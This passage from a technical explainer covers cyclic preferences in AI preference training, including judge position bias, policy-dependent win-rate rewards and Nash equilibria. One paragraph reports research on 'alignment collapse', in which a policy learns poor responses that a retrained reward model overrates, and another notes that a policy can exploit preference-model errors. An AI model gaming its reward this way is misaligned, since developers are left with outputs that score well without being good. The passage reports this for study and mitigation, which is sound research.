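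A judge that compared three answers pair by pair with coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was not far from this. On over 96% of the instructions, its preference on at least one pair changed when the order of the answers changed.

Order effects do not explain all of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo produced some even when it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. Xu and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more non-transitive preferences, while a checklist of criteria slightly reduced non-transitivity.

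GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate, 8.5%, came from three models of similar strength. In preference training, the responses often come from a single model and are likely to be close in quality, so the rate for a developer's own comparisons could be towards the upper end of the range. But a wrong choice does the least harm when the answers are closely matched.

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are much less capable than today's best models, which may be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models' choices, finds that more capable models are less likely to have cyclic preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions. Part of this trend reflects position bias. Without the six most biased models, the correlation is −0.60, and the rank correlation is not statistically significant.

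### Telling a cycle from noise

A skeptic can accept all these measurements and still prefer a single score per response. Cycles are most common between answers of nearly equal quality, where a few careless verdicts can reverse a majority, and position bias creates more of them. If the judge's cycles are mistakes, a preference model that reproduces them learns the mistakes, while a single score combines evidence from many comparisons and averages out much of the error. *ELSPR* (2025) treats AI judges' cycles as mistakes and proposes a method for removing non-transitive preferences from the judges' training data. Even a real cycle may be harmless. If every majority in it is 51 to 49, a model that always gives one of the responses loses to any other response in the cycle by at most that margin.

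The noise argument is hard to answer with ordinary preference data. The table below shows how often the majority votes on three pairs would appear to form a cycle if independent judges labeled each pair. In the first case, preferences are transitive and 60% of judges prefer the better response in every pair. In the second, judges are evenly split on every pair. In the third, preferences form a true cycle, with a two-thirds majority on each pair.

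| Labels per pair | Transitive, 60% majorities | Exact ties | True cycle, 2/3 majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 19% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | 2% | 25% | over 99% |

A true cycle is hard to distinguish from noise with one label per pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data, but easy to distinguish with 101. Exact ties still produce apparent cycles no matter how many labels there are, so a researcher also needs to check that each of the three majorities is clearly above half. About 35 labels per pair are enough to distinguish a two-thirds majority from an even split with reasonable confidence, though narrower majorities require far more.

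A convincing test would therefore collect many labels on the same triples, showing each pair of responses equally often in both orders. Among thousands of triples, some will look cyclic by chance, so half of the labels should be used to pick candidates and the other half to test them. Repeating an identical prompt is not enough for an AI judge, because a judge that always picks its most probable answer will give the same verdict, with the same bias, every time.

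Chawla and colleagues come closest to this design. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, and took repeated samples.

Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if majorities prefer i to j and j to k, the majority preferring i to k is at least as large as the larger of those two. Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent random noise satisfies this condition. The researchers fitted a flexible model of this kind to the choices, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and compared the violations in the simulations with those in the real data.

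For every model on every task, the real data had more violations than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. The average amount by which majorities fell short of the required size exceeded that in the simulations by as much as 9 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

These results rule out sampling noise as the full explanation for these models' violations, but preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example with majorities of 51%, 51% and 99%. Chawla and colleagues do show one cycle, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

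They argue that each model behaves as if it switched between several consistent rankings, like a population of judges who disagree. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking. The gains were largest on the self-driving car dilemmas and half-lives.

A stable pattern can still be a mistake. City sizes have a correct order, so any cycle in a model's comparisons of them is an error. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons place Denver third-largest of the 50 cities, while the most common ranking places it 41st. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, against an average of 5.7%. More labels from the same judge would confirm this pattern but would not make it more worth learning. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no correct order to check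 against, so whether to honor a stable cycle in them is a question about values.

### Finer distinctions can reveal cycles

The number of cycles a researcher finds also depends on how much the analysis aggregates the responses. In Xu and colleagues' study, the judge's preferences were non-transitive on individual instructions, but there were no cycles among the 20 models when the results were averaged over all instructions.

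The same can happen inside a reward network, as Dong and colleagues illustrate with the 2/3 cycle. In their example, the network's only feature is whether an answer is of medium length, so it cannot tell the brief answer from the long one. Two-thirds of judges prefer the brief answer to the medium one, and one-third prefer the long answer to the medium one. These average to an even split, so every comparison the network can distinguish looks like a tie, which equal scores fit perfectly. If a second feature separates brief from long, the cycle returns and no set of scores can fit it.

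The overall fit is equally bad in both cases because the best reward gives all three answers the same score. The extra feature only changes the source of the error.

Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this. They count a triple as a cycle only if each of its majorities exceeds one-half by some margin δ, and they give less weight to triples with a very lopsided pair. The network merges responses it cannot distinguish, which changes the preference probabilities. Let e be the mean squared difference between the true and merged probabilities. The weighted share of cycles in the merged probabilities is then at least the weighted share of true cycles with margin 2δ, minus 3e/δ². Richer features reduce e and so raise this lower bound, although the actual share need not rise at every step.

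The guarantee is weak unless the features are very good. With δ = 0.1, a typical error of 5 percentage points makes e = 0.0025, and the formula subtracts 0.75. The weighted share of cycles can never exceed 0.25, so the result guarantees nothing at that error level.

If richer features include all the information in the old ones, the network can ignore whatever is new, so with unlimited data the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. This is consistent with the theorem. Dong and colleagues found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features, so the increase beyond that point must have come from how the rewards were fitted or measured, for example from having too few comparisons for each distinction. With more data, a developer could keep the richer features without that increase in loss, but the cycles they reveal would remain.

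## Rewards that take the policy as an input

If judges' cycles are real and a developer wants to respect them, the score of a response has to change with its competition. A policy-dependent reward uses the model's own current output as that competition. For a prompt x, a response y and a policy π, it is

r(x, y; π) = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], with y' drawn from π(· | x)

or, written as a sum, Σ π(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x) over all responses y'. This is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to a response the model has just given to the same prompt. To estimate it, a developer samples several responses from the model, has a judge or a preference model compare y with each, and takes the share of comparisons that y wins. A response compared with itself counts as half a win.

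The reward lies between 0 and 1, and a value above 1/2 means that y is better than what the model usually produces. The average reward over the model's own responses is always 1/2, because every pair enters that average in both orders with the same weight, and P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1.

The Borda rule has long ranked candidates by their win rates, but using the model in training to supply the opponents is new. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues wrote this win rate as P(y ≻ π | x), the preference for a response over a distribution, and built training methods for language models on it. A month later, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) called it a "policy-dependent reward model" in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They scaled it from −1 to 1, equivalent to 2r − 1, and trained simulated robots rather than language models, comparing each new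 sequence of movements with a queue of about ten recent ones. In April 2024, Rosset and colleagues wrote it as the reward of a response, in the form above, and applied an approximate version to a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Related methods have since spread. According to *IRPM* (2026), a common way to use pairwise judges in reinforcement learning is to compare the candidate responses to a prompt with one another and convert the results into a reward for each. *Writing-Zero* (2025) presents a version for creative writing that needs fewer comparisons, because it compares every response in a group with one member of that group. If that member is drawn at random from the policy, the result equals r(x, y; π) on average but is much noisier. The method also discards prompts on which the chosen member wins or loses too many of the comparisons.

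### Why the reward can encode any preference table

Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Let δ_z be the policy that always gives the response z. Under this policy, all the weight in the sum falls on z, so

r(y; δ_z) = P(y ≻ z)

Evaluating the reward at δ_z for each z therefore recovers the whole preference table, one column at a time. Two different tables never produce the same policy-dependent reward, and the argument works for every table, with or without cycles. ∎

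A real language model never gives a response with probability exactly 1, but if it gives z with probability 1 − ε, the reward of y is still within ε of P(y ≻ z).

Suppose a reward is linear in the policy, so that R(y; π) = Σ π(z) · M(y, z) for some table of numbers M. Then the reward under an even mixture of two policies is the average of the rewards under each.

**Proposition.** R is the policy-dependent reward of some preference function if and only if every entry of M lies between 0 and 1 and M(y, z) + M(z, y) = 1 for every y and z.

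If R comes from a preference function P, then M(y, z) = R(y; δ_z) = P(y ≻ z), so M has both properties because P does. If M has both properties, it is itself a preference function, and taking P = M gives R. ∎

A response-level reward s(y), which ignores the policy, is the special case in which every entry in y's row of M equals s(y). Setting z = y in the condition gives M(y, y) = 1/2, so s(y) must be 1/2 for every response. A win rate against the model's own output therefore changes with the policy unless judges are evenly split on every pair.

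The reward depends on the policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is exact. If 90% of judges prefer A to B, and the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the reward of A is 0.9 − 0.4p and that of B is 0.5 − 0.4p. Both rewards fall as the policy improves, because each response is compared with A more often, but the gap between them stays at 0.4.

Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the order of the responses by reward is the same for every policy, because a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent, and therefore an opponent sampled from any policy. In general, y has a higher reward than y' under every policy exactly when P(y ≻ z) exceeds P(y' ≻ z) for every z. Otherwise the order can depend on the policy, even if the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example with majorities of 51%, 51% and 99%, b has the highest reward until training makes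 c rare enough for a, the Condorcet winner, to overtake it.

### The cycle in numbers

In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, most judges prefer the brief answer y₁ to the medium answer y₂, the medium answer to the long answer y₃, and the long answer to the brief one. If the model gives them with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, their rewards are

r(y₁; π) = 1/2 + (π₂ − π₃)/6
r(y₂; π) = 1/2 + (π₃ − π₁)/6
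r(y₃; π) = 1/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/6

Each answer gains from the presence of the answer it beats and loses from the presence of the answer that beats it.

| Policy (π₁, π₂, π₃) | Reward of y₁ | Reward of y₂ | Reward of y₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.533 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.450 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.450 | 0.533 | 0.517 | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
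| (1, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | all tied |

The long answer has the highest reward when the model mostly gives brief answers, and the brief answer has the highest reward when the model mostly gives medium ones. Each row is a list of scores, so its order is always consistent. The cycle appears only in how the scores change from one policy to another.

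The rewards at a single policy therefore do not determine the preference table. Suppose that 7/12 of judges preferred y₁ to y₂, while 13/24 preferred y₃ to y₁ and 13/24 preferred y₃ to y₂. These preferences have no cycle, since y₃ beats both of the others, but at the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) they give the same three rewards as the cyclic table: 0.517, 0.450 and 0.533. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) the two tables give different rewards, and the one without a cycle gives 0.529, 0.471 and 0.529.

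For n responses, the rewards at one policy contain n − 1 independent numbers, since their average under the policy must be 1/2. A Bradley-Terry reward has the same number of free values, so the extra capacity comes entirely from changing the policy. Rewards at n − 1 policies are enough to recover the full table if the policies are linearly independent as vectors of probabilities. If two tables give the same rewards at all of these policies, their difference is an antisymmetric matrix that sends n − 1 independent vectors to zero, so its rank is at most 1. An antisymmetric matrix has even rank, so the rank is 0 and the tables are identical.

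Swamy and colleagues write that a preference model learns the matrix of pairwise preferences, while a reward model learns the product of that matrix and the current policy, so the reward model's target changes during training.

### A win rate against fixed opponents

Replacing π with a fixed distribution μ makes the win rate E[P(y ≻ y')], with y' drawn from μ, a response-level reward, even though the formula looks almost identical. Each response then has a single value that doesn't depend on the policy. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, uses such a win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as an ordinary reward inside the standard objective, with the reference policy as the fixed opponent.

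*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed opponents with opponents supplied by the policy. With fixed opponents and a KL penalty, the best policy has the usual explicit formula, proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). When the policy supplies the opponents, π appears on both sides of that formula, so the formula states a condition the policy must satisfy but no longer gives the policy explicitly.

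In the cycle, if the opponents are fixed at μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the long answer y₃ always has the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, training leads to a model that gives only long answers, although two-thirds of judges would prefer a medium one. The reward does not account for this because the opponents are still mostly brief answers.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty also depends on the policy. For each response y, it subtracts τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward, so a response loses reward if the model gives it more often than the reference policy does. However, the penalty contains no information about which responses judges prefer.

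For the earlier policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the penalty changes the scores of y₁, y₂ and y₃ by about −0.041, +0.011 and +0.051. It favors the medium answer over the brief one because the model gives medium answers less often than the reference policy does. But the policy-dependent reward ranks the medium answer last, because it usually loses to the brief answers that make up half the model's output. Developers can use both the reward and the penalty, and Munos et al. and Calandriello et al. keep the penalty as a separate term.

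### A reward model retrained on the policy's own responses

Many developers periodically collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model to them. The resulting reward also depends on the policy, and in the ideal case it ranks responses in the same order as r(y; π).

This follows because an ideal Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their win rate against the comparison distribution, as the Borda rule does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for judges with different hidden circumstances or goals. If both responses in every comparison come from π, the win rate is r(y; π).

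The order is the same, but the fitted scores predict preferences within individual pairs poorly. For the cycle at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.07 for y₁, −0.20 for y₂ and 0.13 for y₃. They predict that 58% of judges prefer the long answer to the medium one, but only a third do. The scores also become outdated as the policy changes. Munos and colleagues point out that developers must then relearn the reward model, whereas they can keep a preference model and add new data to it.

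How much this matters depends on how often the developer refits the reward model. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the standard methods, repeated often enough on fresh comparisons, might reach the same result on average as a policy-dependent reward. Their experiments on simulated robots compared the win-rate method with a demanding version of this alternative, in which the reward model was updated continuously during training. When a known reward determined every preference, a setting that should favor a reward model, the win-rate method learned as fast and sometimes faster. It also tolerated about 10 percentage points more randomly flipped labels before its performance dropped about as much as the reward model's. But part of the reward model's disadvantage may come from having a harder task, since it had to learn to score individual moments from comparisons between whole sequences.

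Retraining can also make a reward model's errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop, called alignment collapse, in which the policy learns to produce poor responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the error. The paper attributes the collapse to standard algorithms updating the policy as if the reward model were fixed, which ignores how the policy's current responses will affect the retrained reward model.

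Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that an optimizer would use if it took this effect into account:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when y gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the average reward of the policy's responses. The inner product ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩ therefore measures how much producing y now will raise or lower the policy's rewards after retraining.

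In the simplest setting, the reward model is a least-squares fit to each response's true value. If the model overrates a response y, more training on y lowers its score and usually the scores of similar responses. The extra term, which standard training omits, is then negative and discourages the policy from exploiting the error.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds a penalty that approximates the missing term with little computation. It prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In simulations with small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, a limitation that more data from the current policy cannot fix.

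A policy-dependent reward with a fixed preference function lacks this feedback loop. The policy changes which opponents appear, but not the probability that judges prefer one response to another. If a trained preference model replaces the judges, the policy can still exploit that model's errors, though those errors do not grow through retraining. Retraining the preference model on the policy's responses could bring the loop back.

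### Rewards that are nonlinear in the policy

Some training signals depend on the policy in a way that no preference table can produce. The most familiar comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

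Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and the group is large. If half of the policy's answers are correct, a correct answer gets A = 1. If only a tenth are correct, it gets A = 3. If nine-tenths are correct, it gets A = 1/3. An even mixture of the last two policies is correct half the time, so its correct answers get A = 1. If A were linear in the policy, they would get the average of 3 and 1/3, about 1.67.

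This dependence on the policy doesn't let GRPO express a cycle. Subtracting the same mean from every reward and dividing by the same positive number never changes their order, so a correct answer has a higher value than an incorrect one whatever the policy is. Win rates normalized in the same way would still change order with the policy, so they would still reflect the cycle.

Training on ranks has the same limit. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the rewards within each group. It reached quality comparable to GRPO's in substantially fewer training steps on tasks such as summarization and chat. A response's rank depends on the policy, because the policy generates the other responses in its group. But the ranks come from one score per response, so if y outranks y' in one group, it outranks y' in every group that contains both. The improvement therefore shows a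 benefit of using relative scores, but it doesn't show whether cyclic preferences matter.

### What a preference table leaves out

A policy-dependent reward can represent any preference function. However, a preference function gives only the probability that judges prefer one response to another, not how strongly they prefer it.

Halpern and colleagues show that populations with different average benefits can produce the same choice probabilities when a judge's chance of choosing a response is a nonlinear function of how much better the judge finds it. Suppose each judge chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. In one population, everyone values y 0.15 more than y', so 54% of choices favor y. In another, two-thirds of people value y 1.39 more than y' and choose it 80% of the time, while the remaining third value it 4.6 less and choose it 1% of the time. This population also chooses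 y 54% of the time, but on average values it 0.61 less than y'. A joke that most people find fairly funny and a minority finds deeply offensive could produce this pattern.

The policy-dependent reward is the same in both populations for every policy, so telling them apart requires other information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each judge can identify the mix of types in the population. They also report that the time a judge takes to choose can carry information about strength of preference.

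The table also leaves out preferences over whole sets of responses. The chance that one policy beats another is an average over pairs of responses, one drawn from each policy. Suppose judges find a hundred jokes equally funny. A model that always tells the same one then ties with a model that picks among all hundred, although someone who asks for a joke every day would prefer the second model. A judge may also want a model to be equally willing to criticize two political parties. Judging this requires comparing the model's answers to different prompts, but r(x, y; π) uses only responses to the same prompt.

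Sets also matter when a model can offer several answers at once. In the cycle, suppose one model shows the brief, medium and long answers together, and each judge picks a favorite. Against any single answer, two of the three groups of judges prefer their pick from the set, and the third group's pick is that same answer. Counting ties as half, the set wins 5/6 of the time. So even a policy that no single-answer policy beats more than half the time can lose heavily to this model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) therefore states the one-half guarantee only against models that give a single output.

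Pairwise probabilities are not enough to calculate how often a response would be preferred to every other response in a set. If half of the judges prefer y to y' and half prefer y to y'', the share who prefer y to both could be anything from zero to one-half, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

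## What it means to optimize a reward that changes with the policy

Training with an ordinary reward aims to raise the average reward of the model's responses. This can't be the goal with a policy-dependent reward, because the opponents improve exactly as fast as the model does.

### Why there is nothing to maximize

As noted earlier, a policy's own responses always have an average reward of 1/2. To prove this, fix a prompt and write the average as

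V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y; π) = Σ π(y) π(y') P(y ≻ y')

The last sum runs over all ordered pairs, so swapping the labels y and y' leaves it unchanged. V(π) therefore also equals Σ π(y) π(y') P(y' ≻ y). Adding the two expressions gives 2V(π) = Σ π(y) π(y') = 1, so V(π) is 1/2 for every policy.

In the earlier example where 90% of judges prefer A to B, both rewards fall as the policy gives A more often, which keeps the average reward at 1/2. With a KL penalty, the objective becomes 1/2 − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is largest at the reference policy. An optimizer that accounted for how the reward changes with the policy would therefore undo all preference training.

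Algorithms avoid this by holding the opponents fixed during each step. If the opponents give A with probability p and the policy moves to giving it with probability q, the policy's win rate against them is 0.5 + 0.4(q − p), so the step favors A. Calandriello and colleagues write this as a stop-gradient, which means the algorithm samples opponents from the current policy but ignores how changing the policy would change those samples. After the step, the algorithm updates the opponents, and the average reward returns to 1/2. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't mean that training has stalled. To see progress, a developer has to measure the win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy.

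Fixing the opponents gives each step a direction, but the steps may not converge. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, always switching to the best reply would take a model from brief answers to long ones, then to medium ones and back to brief. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) take smaller steps because they consider full best replies unstable.

### The equilibrium that replaces a maximum

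Instead of a maximum, these methods look for a policy π* that no response can beat more than half the time:

r(y; π*) ≤ 1/2 for every response y

No response has a reward above 1/2 against π*, and the average reward under π* is exactly 1/2, so every response that π* gives must have a reward of exactly 1/2. Responses it never gives can have lower rewards. No other policy can beat π* more than half the time, because a policy's win rate against π* is an average of the rewards r(y; π*).

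To see that such a policy exists, imagine two players who choose policies π and π', respectively. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π'), the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from π', and the second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), two-player games like this are the most common way to formalize alignment problems in game theory.

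John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, for a finite set of responses,

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π')

The left side is at most 1/2, because the second player can always copy the first. The right side is at least 1/2, because the first player can copy the second. Both sides therefore equal 1/2, and some policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every π'. Taking π' to be the policy that always gives y yields r(y; π*) ≤ 1/2. ∎

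The second player is needed only for the proof. Liu and colleagues show that if two different policies form an equilibrium, each also forms one with itself, so a developer needs to train only one model. Rosset and colleagues point out that voting theorists have studied this equilibrium concept since the 1960s as the minimax winner, also known as the von Neumann winner.

The theorem requires that players can choose any mixture of responses. If training could reach only the three policies from the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 9, none would satisfy the equilibrium condition, because each loses to another in five of nine pairings. A neural network can reach far more policies, but not every mixture, so the policies it can reach aren't guaranteed to include an exact equilibrium.

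In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, none of the three rewards given earlier can exceed 1/2 at equilibrium, which requires π₂ ≤ π₃ ≤ π₁ ≤ π₂. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

Unequal majorities lead to unequal probabilities. In a cycle where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, let m₁₂, m₂₃ and m₃₁ be the amounts by which the three majorities exceed one-half. Setting every reward to 1/2 gives

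π₁ : π₂ : π₃ = m₂₃ : m₃₁ : m₁₂

Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If y₁ beats y₂ 90% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 60% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 60% of the time, the equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ one-sixth each and y₃ two-thirds. Yet y₁ has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank it first. y₃ gets the largest share because only y₂ beats it, and y₂ usually loses to y₁.

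Small changes in the population move these probabilities only slightly. In Munos and colleagues' example with three types of judge, a slight change in the mix makes a reward-trained policy jump from one response to another. But if one type's share falls by one percentage point, the equilibrium moves only from a third each to about 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. The response that type favors becomes slightly more common, and the one on which it has no firm view becomes rarer, so equilibrium probabilities are not vote shares.

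### When the equilibrium is a single response

A pure equilibrium always gives the same response, while a mixed one spreads its probability over several. The equilibrium is pure when a Condorcet winning response exists and mixed when none does, so preferences that contain a cycle can still have a pure equilibrium.

**Theorem (Liu and colleagues).** If no two responses tie, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winning response. In that case, always giving that response is the only equilibrium.

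Under the policy that always gives z, the reward of any other response y is P(y ≻ z). This policy is an equilibrium exactly when none of these probabilities exceeds 1/2. Without ties, this means a majority prefers z in each pairwise comparison with another response, so z is the Condorcet winner.

For uniqueness, suppose z is the Condorcet winning response and π is any equilibrium. The reward r(z; π) averages 1/2, for the times z meets itself, with numbers above 1/2, for the times it meets anything else. It exceeds 1/2 unless π gives only z, and no reward may exceed 1/2 at an equilibrium. ∎

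Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the four responses mentioned earlier, three of which form a cycle. Each entry is the probability that a judge prefers the response in the row to the one in the column.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

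If the model always gives y₄, the rewards are those in the last column, and none exceeds 1/2. The cycle among the other three responses does not affect the equilibrium.

The equilibrium can also differ from the result of standard training when the preferences contain no cycle. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two of five judges rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Three of the five judges prefer y₃ to each alternative, so the equilibrium policy always gives y₃. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks y₁ first, because y₁ has an average win rate of 70% and y₃ has one of 60%. A policy trained on that reward without a KL penalty always gives y₁.

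Without ties, a mixed equilibrium must include at least three responses. If it contained only two, the one that beats the other would have a reward above 1/2. All of its responses come from the top tier of the majority ranking. If that tier has three members, the equilibrium uses all of them, but in a larger tier it may leave some out. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four in which the equilibrium uses three responses with probability 1/3 each and omits the fourth. One of those three does at least as well as the fourth against every opponent, so there is no reason to include both.

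Liu and colleagues see mixed equilibria as a way to preserve minority preferences without a KL penalty, because under the Luce model a Condorcet winner (a response that a majority prefers to each of the others) becomes rare as the number of responses grows. When one does exist, the equilibrium excludes every other response, even if each majority is only 51%.

### Adding the KL penalty

In practice developers also want to keep the model near the reference policy. Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from it, so that the first player's payoff is

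P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Recent work such as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same game. If the opponent stays fixed at π*, the opponent's penalty is a constant, and the first player faces the standard training problem with the reward r(y; π*). That problem has the explicit solution derived earlier, and at an equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, so

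π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y; π*)/τ)

An algorithm must search for a policy that satisfies this fixed-point equation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a game theory term for an equilibrium in which players favor better options without always choosing the best one.

Munos and colleagues prove that the solution exists and is unique, which isn't always true without the penalty. (If judges are evenly split on every pair, for example, every policy is an equilibrium.) For uniqueness, suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

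τ log(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) = r(y; π₁) − r(y; π₂) + constant

Multiply both sides by d(y) = π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes τ times KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The constant drops out because d sums to zero, which leaves Σ d(y) d(y') P(y ≻ y') on the right. Exchanging labels as before shows that this is half of (Σ d(y))², which is zero. Both divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are identical. ∎

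The KL penalty weakens the guarantee. No policy scores more than 1/2 against π* once its penalty is subtracted, but a policy far from the reference may still win most comparisons with π*. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee π* a win rate of at least 1/2 only when the KL terms are negligible.

In the cycle, if the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium is also uniform at any τ. If the reference policy instead gives brief, medium and long answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the equilibrium gives them about 46%, 24% and 30% of the time at τ = 0.1, and about 34%, 32% and 34% at τ = 0.01.

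### Why the result differs even under Bradley-Terry

In the earlier example with two responses A and B, 90% of judges prefer A, the reference policy is uniform, and τ = 1. Standard training produces a policy that gives A 90% of the time. With the policy-dependent reward, the rewards of A and B differ by 0.4 at every policy, so the odds of A at equilibrium are exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, and the policy gives A only about 60% of the time.

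The preferences in this example fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The two methods differ because a Bradley-Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, whereas a win rate must lie between 0 and 1. With two responses, the gap between the win rates is P(A ≻ B) − 1/2, which cannot exceed 1/2. Lowering τ increases the effect of a given gap, but no single value makes the two methods agree for every preference. The last column below uses τ = 0.182, which makes them agree when P(A ≻ B) is 90%.

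| Judges preferring A | Standard training, τ = 1 | Equilibrium, τ = 1 | Equilibrium, τ = 0.182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 94% |

The last row matters in practice because, with few labels per pair, the labels are often unanimous even when the population disagrees. A Bradley-Terry reward with a free value for each response then has an infinite gap between the two responses, and the trained policy gives A every time despite the KL penalty. With a win rate, unanimity counts only slightly more than a 99% majority. However, a developer who wants the policy to nearly always give A must use a small τ, which also weakens the protection against errors in the preference model.

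If Bradley-Terry holds and there are no ties, the two methods converge on the same policy as τ approaches zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the response with the highest reward is also the Condorcet winner under these conditions, so both methods give only that response in the limit.

The 60% policy also shows how the penalty weakens the equilibrium's guarantee. A model that always gives A beats this policy 66% of the time, but always giving A is so far from the uniform reference that the penalty outweighs the gain.

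### Choosing the opponents

A developer who uses win rates must choose where the opposing responses come from. With only two possible responses, A and B, this choice has no effect because the reward gap between them is always P(A ≻ B) − 1/2. With three or more, the choice can change the result.

The simplest option is a fixed comparison distribution μ, such as the responses in an existing dataset. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, describe the ΨPO family of objectives, which maximize the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) minus a KL penalty, with y drawn from the policy and y' from μ. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, averaging over y' gives r(y) minus a constant, and the objective reduces to standard training. IPO uses the probability itself, so its reward is the win rate against μ discussed earlier. Under either objective, the best policy may do poorly against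 responses unlike those in μ.

The second option is the current policy itself, an approach known as self-play. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if IPO's training pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, with a stop-gradient on the sampling, training can settle only at the KL-regularized equilibrium. But under Bradley-Terry, DPO trained on the policy's own responses can still settle at the standard solution, which gives A 90% of the time in the example above rather than 60%.

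Munos and colleagues propose a compromise that samples opponents from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 makes the reference policy a fixed opponent. One reason to mix in the reference is that the preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those in its training data.

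Mixing changes the target, though. Training now comes to rest at a policy π_β that is the best reply to the mixture and not to itself:

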